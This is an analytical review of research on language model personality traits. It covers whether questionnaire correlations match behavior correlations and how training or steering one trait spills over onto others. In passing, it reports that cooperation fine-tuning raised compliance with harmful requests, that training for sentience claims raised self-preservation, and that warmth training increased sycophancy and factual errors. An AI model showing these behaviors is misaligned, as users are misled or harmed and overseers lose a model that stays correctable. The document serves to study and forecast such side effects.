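A short calculation shows why behaviors may not correlate in the same pattern as questionnaire scores, even if each score predicts its own behavior, unless the scores predict behavior extremely well.

Take two traits and put every measure on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Call the questionnaire scores s₁ and s₂ and the matching behaviors b₁ and b₂. We can then write:

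b₁ = v·s₁ + e₁

b₂ = v·s₂ + e₂

Here v is the predictive validity, which we assume is the same for both traits. The remainders, e₁ and e₂, are everything about the behaviors that the scores don't predict. If neither remainder is related to either score, multiplying the two equations and averaging over all models gives:

correlation of b₁ and b₂ = v²·r + covariance of e₁ and e₂

where r is the correlation between the two questionnaire scores. The validity appears squared because the link runs from one behavior to its score, across to the other score, and then to the other behavior.

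Suppose r is 0.6 and v is 0.4. This is a generous validity for models, although Kocielnik and colleagues found an average of 0.40 within models on three tasks when specific questions and the task shared a conversation. The scores then contribute 0.4² × 0.6, or 0.096, to the correlation between the behaviors. Each remainder has a variance of 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, so their covariance can be anywhere from −0.84 to 0.84. The correlation between the behaviors can therefore be anywhere from −0.74 to 0.94. The table shows how the limits change with validity when r stays at 0.6:

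| Validity | Contribution of the scores | Lowest possible correlation | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.74 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | −0.42 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The behaviors are certain to correlate positively only when v, the validity of each questionnaire score, exceeds 1/√(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the two scores. This threshold is about 0.79 when r = 0.6, and 0.71 even when the scores are perfectly correlated. Measured validities are much lower, at about 0.20 for broad traits in people and an average of 0.09 for Contreras's questionnaire in models.

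Correlations near these limits are unlikely. The average correlation of 0.54 in Petrova and Burden's data suggests that the parts of the behaviors that the scores don't predict would often vary together, perhaps because of capability or safety training. If the questionnaire scores for two of those behaviors correlated with each other at r = 0.6, and each score correlated with its behavior at v = 0.4, about 0.44 of the 0.54 would come from influences that the questionnaires don't capture. The questionnaire and behavior matrices might then look alike, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the scores' validity.

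The calculation also assumes that each remainder is unrelated to the other trait's score. If self-reported cooperation can help predict cautious behavior even after accounting for self-reported caution, the limits widen. With r = 0.6 and v = 0.4, the correlation between behaviors could then be anything from −1 to 1, and v would have to exceed 0.95 to guarantee a positive correlation.

Random noise in the tasks narrows the limits instead, because noise in one task shouldn't be related to noise in another. If half of the variation in each behavior were noise, the limits would move from −0.74 and 0.94 to −0.24 and 0.44, so the correlation could still be negative or positive.

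### Data that could support a comparison

Several studies have collected both questionnaire scores and behavior measures without comparing their correlation matrices. Contreras probably comes closest to allowing that comparison, with five self-report scores and five rated behaviors for the same 25 models. The data are public, so anyone could compare the correlations among the behavior ratings with those among the self-report scores. But five traits give only ten correlations per matrix. The raters also judged all five behaviors from the same reply, so a generally good or bad impression could have affected all their ratings.

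Liu and colleagues have a better range of traits. Their 20 facets, each with a questionnaire score and a behavior score, would give 190 correlations per matrix. But they compared the levels of the scores instead of these correlations, and they tested nine models from three families. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so most of the 190 would be noise. Yang and colleagues published Big Five scores for both self-reports and decisions, but their 14 models are also too few.

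Prama and colleagues also discuss behavior, but only documented failures. They point out that models describe themselves as precise yet invent facts, and describe themselves as kind yet flatter users. These examples can show that a self-description is too favorable, but they don't measure a correlation between behaviors.

### How to compare the two patterns

A proper test would need about ten traits, each measured by a questionnaire scale and at least two different tasks. With only one task per trait, the researcher couldn't separate the effects of the trait from those of the task. Half of the questionnaire items should be reverse-keyed. Frey and colleagues used a similar design to study risk-taking in people, and found different patterns of correlation among the questionnaires than among the tasks.

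Each questionnaire and task should be run in a separate conversation, because a questionnaire could otherwise prime the model to show the same pattern in its behavior. Tasks with countable outcomes, such as cards turned or false messages sent, would avoid the problem of a shared judge. If tasks need judges, different judges should score different behaviors.

The simplest way to compare the two matrices is to list the correlations above the diagonal in each and correlate the two lists. This is the Mantel statistic, which *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* uses. With ten traits, each list has 45 correlations. These aren't independent, because each trait appears in nine of them, so the usual significance test doesn't apply. The researcher can instead shuffle the trait labels in one matrix thousands of times and count how often the shuffled version matches the other matrix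 at least as well as the real one does.

Like Tucker's congruence, the Mantel statistic can be high even when the behavioral correlations are much weaker than the questionnaire correlations. The researcher should therefore also report the average difference between matching entries in the two correlation matrices.

Another weakness of Tucker's congruence is that it can be high when there is one general factor, even if the traits load on it in the opposite order. For example, if three traits have questionnaire loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and behavioral loadings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the congruence is still 0.90 because all the loadings are positive. This is below the usual threshold of 0.95, but it could be mistaken for a close match. Shuffling the trait labels helps here too, because it shows how high the congruence would be if the traits didn't correspond.

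#### How many models?

Noise in the individual correlations would make even identical patterns look different. Suppose the questionnaire and behavior matrices have the same true correlations, spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25 models, the chance error in each entry is also about 0.2, so the two observed matrices would correlate only about 0.5. With 100 models, they would correlate about 0.8. This assumes that the errors in the two matrices are unrelated and that the models are independent.

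Real models aren't independent, because many share training data or descend from the same base model. In the follow-up by Plisiecki and colleagues, the series a model belonged to explained about 16% to 22% of the variation in scores. To allow for this, a researcher would need more than 100 models and should check that the result holds after leaving out each developer's models in turn. A sample this large is feasible for questionnaires, since Plisiecki and colleagues obtained usable scores from 183 open models. Most of the expense would come from running 20 behavioral tasks on each model.

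#### Ruling out a match that comes from wording

*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) shows that two correlation matrices can agree even when the scores don't track individuals. Lin used language models to score psychiatric symptoms from clinical interviews with 275 people, then compared the correlations among these scores with those among the people's own questionnaire answers. The correlations still agreed when Lin gave participants someone else's answers, because exchanging complete sets of answers doesn't change a correlation matrix. The pattern from the interviews also resembled the wording of the questionnaire more closely than people's answers to it.

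A study of models should therefore include a third matrix, calculated from the wording of the items alone. If the behavioral matrix matches the questionnaire matrix no better than it matches this third one, the models' answers have added nothing to what the wording already predicts. The researcher should also repeat the comparison among models of similar capability, because differences in capability could make otherwise unrelated measures correlate and so produce a match.

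The same data would show whether each questionnaire score predicts the matching behavior better than it predicts other behaviors. For example, self-reported caution might correlate 0.3 with cautious play, but also 0.3 with cooperation and honesty. The caution score would then predict good behavior in general, and the questionnaire's separate trait names would add no information about what a model does.

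## Can trait correlations forecast the side effects of an edit?

Trait correlations have so far forecast side effects only weakly. In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues found that a forecast based on human trait correlations had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the side effects of fine-tuning. A forecast that ignored which trait the training targeted reached 0.58. They didn't test forecasts based on correlations in models' own questionnaire answers.

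### Why a correlation may not survive an edit

Shared training can make two traits correlate across models even if neither affects the other. Suppose the amount of training for general good conduct correlates 0.7 with caution and 0.7 with cooperation. If nothing else connects the two traits, they correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 across models. But an edit that acts only on caution leaves cooperation unchanged, and an edit that repeats some of the original training raises both equally. A forecast based on 0.49 is wrong in both cases, and we can't tell from the correlation which kind of edit a prompt or dataset will make.

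Trait correlations did not seem to forecast a persona's side effects in Han and colleagues' self-report data. Self-regulation correlated positively with agreeableness and openness in instruction-tuned models, but a self-regulation persona seemed to lower both. Depending on the persona's wording, the regression coefficients were between −1.1 and −1.8 for agreeableness and between −2.2 and −2.8 for openness. Conscientiousness had the largest positive coefficient (4.2 to 4.8), well above self-regulation itself (2.2 to 2.9). Extraversion and neuroticism barely changed, though they had the strongest correlations with self-regulation in the tuned models.

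But with all six traits in one regression, a trait can rise and still get a negative coefficient. Suppose the persona raises conscientiousness by 2 standard deviations and agreeableness by 0.5, and the two traits correlate 0.6 among runs with the same prompt. Agreeableness then gets a coefficient of (0.5 − 0.6 × 2)/(1 − 0.6²), or about −1.1, even though it rose. Comparing average scores with and without the persona would show whether agreeableness fell.

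Steering experiments give clearer evidence that behaviors vary together differently under intervention than in ordinary replies. Ong and colleagues scored three small models on 67 behaviors and found that a single pattern, ranging from elaborate replies full of explanation and initiative to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in steering's effects. Without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variation in replies. Averaging may explain some of the difference, since each steering effect combines results from up to 96 prompts and so contains less noise. Still, correlations from ordinary replies would be a poor guide to how strongly these behaviors change together under steering.

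Of the pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty did. A symmetric forecast, which predicts the same sign in both directions, gets one sign wrong in each of these. It could still predict 87% to 91% of the signs correctly across all the pairs, so opposite signs alone can't explain why forecasts do badly.

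### How to measure spillover

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits from psychology and AI safety, including agreeableness, cooperation, honesty-humility, narcissism, power-seeking and willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and raised one trait at a time in four ways:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
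- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a judge gives its answers a high score for the trait

Some methods were impossible or unavailable for some models, which left 240 runs. The researchers dropped 24 of these because the targeted trait hardly rose. Fine-tuning for agreeableness, for example, worked only in the base model, so the results provide little evidence about the side effects of making a finished assistant more agreeable.

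Each trait has at least 100 test questions. A judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, first checks whether a reply provides evidence about the trait, then scores the reply from 0 to 100. The scores are based on what the tested model writes, not on questionnaire answers, although a few traits, such as claiming to be sentient, concern how a model describes itself.

A change near the end of the scale can matter more than an equal change in the middle, so the researchers convert each score s to a proportion q = (s + 0.5)/101 and take ln(q/(1 − q)). A rise from 95 to 99 then counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 80. They average the results over the test questions and divide by the standard deviation of that trait's results across all versions of the model. If L_B is the final figure for trait B, the spillover from trait A is:

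S(A→B) = L_B after raising A − L_B before

A spillover of 0.5 means B rose by half a standard deviation. Untargeted traits typically moved up or down about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

### Which forecasts worked?

The 62 successful fine-tuning runs that raised a trait produced 1,426 spillovers, since each run can affect 23 other traits. The table shows how well various forecasts ranked the spillovers. The last column converts each rank correlation into the chance that the forecast puts two random spillovers in the right order, assuming that forecasts and spillovers both follow bell curves.

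| Forecast | Rank correlation | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| Drift (average effect of fine-tuning on other traits) | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | 62% |
| Human trait correlations | 0.32 | 61% |
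| The model's own prediction | 0.24 | 58% |
| Spillover in the reverse direction | 0.18 | 56% |

The rows don't all cover exactly the same runs, so small differences between them mean little. Examples in the prompt forecast the effects of fine-tuning well in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67) but poorly in the finished version (0.16).

The best forecast comes from doing the same training on another model and measuring every trait. This could save an editor money if the other model is smaller or if someone has already published the results. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) supports this approach, because it found that for a given pair of domains, the relationship between how much a model learns in one and how much carries over to the other was about the same across model families and sizes.

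But part of the agreement between models may come from the training data. All three learned from the same example answers, most written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the answers meant to show cooperation also sounded stern, all three would learn to sound stern. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. In a side experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that other models had written without any target trait. With Qwen3-8B's answers, Llama's traits moved strongly toward Qwen's (a correlation of 0.90), but with Nemotron's answers the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

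Testing an edit with a system prompt takes less compute than fine-tuning because it needs no training. A developer could prompt the model for the desired trait, measure the side effects, and then decide which ones to check after fine-tuning.

#### How much is drift?

The drift forecast for a trait is the same whichever trait the fine-tuning targets. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B for other traits, its care for the user fell by 0.99 on average, its claims of sentience rose by 0.72 and its compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56. Training on neutral data moved the same three traits in the same directions, but only by 0.34, 0.15 and 0.15.

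Across all 24 traits, Qwen's drift correlated 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished one. The correlation was still 0.72 after adjusting for starting scores, so extreme scores moving toward the middle don't fully explain it. Fine-tuning seems to undo some of the character that the developers trained into the model.

Drift may also explain why spillover in one direction predicted spillover in the reverse direction so poorly. If every edit lowers care for the user and hardly any edit changes narcissism, training for narcissism will reduce care, but training for care won't reduce narcissism. With reinforcement learning, spillover in one direction predicted the reverse much better, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Trait correlations are always symmetric, so they might predict the side effects of reinforcement learning better than those of fine-tuning.

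Human trait correlations can't include drift, so 0.32 could understate how well they predict the part of spillover that depends on the target. Checking this would require subtracting each trait's drift and repeating the comparison, which Hunter and colleagues don't report doing.

### Where human correlations succeed and fail

Claude Opus 5.5 made the human forecast from a written list of findings, such as a correlation of about −0.40 between honesty-humility and narcissism, rather than from a published correlation matrix. It gave each of the 24 traits loadings on six broad human factors, then calculated each forecast as 0.8 times the cosine similarity of the two traits' loadings, reducing it for traits with no close human counterpart. The figure of 0.32 therefore measures how well Claude's summary of human psychology forecasts side effects. Claude did about as well when it could use any method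 (0.29 to 0.35 over repeated runs), so the instruction to follow human psychology didn't improve its forecasts.

Human correlations forecast spillovers better for the pairs of traits with the strongest evidence from people. The rank correlation for those pairs was 0.41, though it was based on only 58 spillovers. The forecasts were also fairly good for spillover onto narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests (0.49 to 0.71). For spillover onto self-preservation, which has no clear human counterpart, the rank correlation was −0.14.

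Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the predicted 0.60. Training for narcissism was also predicted to lower honesty-humility by 0.60, but lowered it by only 0.08. The effects were similarly uneven for spitefulness and power-seeking. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. The largest reported miss was for certainty, the habit of stating positions confidently. Training for it lowered agreeableness by 2.2, although the predicted change was about zero.

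Human trait correlations correlate with the models' spillovers at 0.32, and the three models' spillovers correlate with one another at about 0.69. Hunter and colleagues therefore say that human correlations capture about half of the predictable signal. Measured by variance, the share is closer to a fifth (0.32²/0.69²).

#### Cooperation training

For someone editing a model's traits, the forecast's most important failure was on cooperation, where it predicted the wrong direction of change for several important traits. Averaged over the three models, fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and it lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. The forecast from human psychology was the opposite in all four cases. Across everything that cooperation training affected, the rank correlation between the forecast and the results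 was −0.44.

Some of this is probably drift. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B for other traits raised harmful compliance by 0.56 and lowered care for the user by 0.99, so cooperation training may have added little to the rise in harmful compliance and nothing to the drop in care. An exact comparison would need the drift for all three models. The requests in the compliance test are also for help in harming, sabotaging or retaliating against a particular person or group, and a model that has learned to cooperate may go along with the user.

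Whatever the cause, a developer who trusted correlations found in humans would have expected cooperation training to make the model safer, and might not have tested whether it still refused harmful requests. Other apparently harmless edits also had unwelcome effects in all three models. Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training them to follow rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57.

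#### Would a model's own questionnaire do better?

Hunter and colleagues gave their models no personality questionnaires, so the result for human correlations doesn't show whether the models' own correlations would forecast side effects. The models' correlations could do better if they reflect links that training created and people don't have, but they could also lead to the same mistakes. In the tuned models that Han and colleagues studied, self-reported self-regulation rose with all the desirable traits they measured. If self-reported cooperation also rose with those traits, a forecast from the questionnaires would, like the one from human correlations, have predicted that cooperation training makes a model more agreeable.

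In a different kind of self-report, each model directly predicted whether training on one trait would raise, lower or not change another, and got the direction right 60% of the time. Claude reached 64% with one of its best methods. These predictions test a model's knowledge of training, whereas a forecast from questionnaires would use only the correlations between the model's trait scores.

### Three factors among edited models

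The edited copies also have a correlation structure of their own. Hunter and colleagues took 19 of the traits and treated the 73 to 89 edited copies of each model as a population, as psychologists would treat a sample of people. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation:

| Traits with high positive loadings | Traits with negative loadings |
|---|---|
| Narcissism (0.86), claims of superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) | None |
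| Agreeableness (0.88), care for the user (0.83), care for animals (0.59) | Punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44), neuroticism (−0.43) |
| Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) | None above 0.40 in size |

The factor structure in the models partly resembles the one in people. In people, honesty-humility predicts cooperation in economic games better than agreeableness does, and in the models cooperation and honesty-humility share a factor. But honesty-humility and narcissism, which are near-opposites in people, belong to separate factors in the models. Spitefulness goes with low agreeableness in the models, whereas in people it goes with narcissism and power-seeking. Self-preservation hardly loads on any factor, and it also hardly loaded on the general factor in Petrova and Burden's comparison of finished models.

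That comparison found one dominant factor across 24 models. The results may differ because developers' training changes some traits together and an edit can change them separately, although the two studies also measured different behaviors.

The three factors were very similar in all three models, with a Tucker's congruence of at least 0.92. But the researchers chose which traits to raise, and those choices affect which traits vary together. The factors also depend on pooling results from prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait support only one or two factors when analyzed alone. Factor loadings, like correlations, have no direction, so they could not show that training for honesty-humility lowers narcissism while training for narcissism does not lower honesty-humility.

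### Do steering vectors affect only their own trait?

Steering a model toward one trait usually changes other traits too, sometimes more than the intended one. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* tested steering vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

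All five vectors made the model ask less and act more. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and lowered persistence by 0.52. Even the deference vector reduced deference. The vectors were nearly orthogonal to one another, so no one could have predicted these effects from the vectors alone.

The measures may make the traits look more alike than they are. The experiment counted a task as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything and as deferential if it asked at least once, so one score is the exact reverse of the other. The scores for tool use and risk also come from counts of tool calls. But they aren't defined by whether the model asks the user questions, and they rose under all five vectors, so some of the shared effect is probably real, though it was measured in only one model.

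The experiment also shows that a direction inside a model can predict a trait well without giving good control over it. The directions for risk-taking and tool use distinguished prompts written to show a lot of the trait from those written to show a little about equally well (R² of about 0.79 for both). Adding the tool-use direction made the model search the web far more often, but adding the risk-taking direction mostly stopped it from asking questions, and it didn't take other actions instead.

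*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) compared side effects with a pattern found in people, in whom agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. The researchers steered 13 open models toward and away from each Big Five trait while the models answered open-ended questions about what they would do. They checked four pairs of traits and counted a pair as a match only if every available correlation had the same sign as in people, regardless of which trait they steered or in which direction.

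Of the 52 combinations of model and pair, 24 matched (46%). The pair of agreeableness and conscientiousness matched in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness matched in only one. It's hard to say whether 46% is good, because the match rate expected by chance depends on how the signs of a pair's four correlations are related. It would be about 6% if the signs were random and independent, and 50% if they were random but always agreed with one another.

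Blas and colleagues also report a leakage score of 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B. The score is the average absolute correlation between the target trait and the other traits, so it measures how consistently the other traits move with the target. They describe it as how far those traits move per unit of steering, but a trait that rises by only a hundredth of a point at every step would still have a correlation of 1. The trait scores also came from small classifiers trained on the same statements that produced the vectors. If the statements written to sound agreeable also sounded conscientious, the two traits would seem to rise together regardless of what the model had learned about people.

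### Warmth training and accuracy

The best-controlled example of a side effect concerns warmth, a quality close to agreeableness. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, on replies from real conversations that they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then tested the models on factual and medical questions with known answers.

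Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London") and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

Drift can't easily explain this result. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates changed by −13 to +3 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and, with one exception, general knowledge. Because the questions have correct answers, the result depends much less on a judge's impression than a score for agreeableness or care would.

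Human trait correlations would have predicted this loss of accuracy poorly. Agreeable people tend to cheat slightly less, so an editor might expect a warmer model to be at least as honest. Ibrahim and colleagues predicted the loss from a more specific observation, that people often soften or withhold the truth to avoid upsetting someone. A general correlation between two traits can hide this conflict between warmth and honesty, because it arises only when the honest answer is unwelcome.

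Models trained for warmth refused harmful requests as often as the original models, unlike those trained for cooperation. This difference appeared even though warmth and cooperation sound similar and are both desirable. The training data and tests also differed, so the traits may not be the only cause.

The researchers also used a system prompt to ask three models to be warm. Accuracy fell again, but the drops were smaller and less consistent, reaching up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Han and colleagues tested an agreeable persona on moral dilemmas, which have no correct answers, so they couldn't have detected such a loss.

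### Forecasts from the model or the training data

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to forecast side effects without trait correlations. The researchers trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They then measured how often each model acted on 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations when it expressed each value predicted them much better, with a correlation of about 0.45.

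Their results also suggest that a symmetric forecast can sometimes be reasonable. When they averaged the two directions of each training effect, the averaged table correlated 0.89 with the original. That figure would be about 0.71 even if the two directions were unrelated, so 0.89 implies a correlation of roughly 0.58 between an effect and its reverse. This is far above the 0.18 that Hunter and colleagues found for fine-tuning. A table of correlations might therefore forecast side effects better for values in base models than for traits in finished assistants, but nobody has shown that it does.

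Ong and colleagues learned from ordinary replies how a change at one layer spreads to later layers, then used this to forecast the effects of steering. Their method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as important. The size of an effect depended mainly on the behavior being measured and much less on the one being steered, a pattern that resembles drift. The method needs access to the model's activations, so people who can only fine-tune a commercial model through its developer's service can't use it.

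*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts from a dataset, before training, whether it will make a model broadly misaligned. Filtering training data with these forecasts often reduced misalignment on a multiple-choice test, but the benefit was unclear in tests of behavior.

Until recently, researchers had only a few dozen known examples of surprising side effects to test such methods on. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) adds 6,575 datasets that affect eight behaviors, with a rating of how surprising each one is. Researchers could use these to test whether trait correlations ever predict a side effect that an editor wouldn't have guessed.
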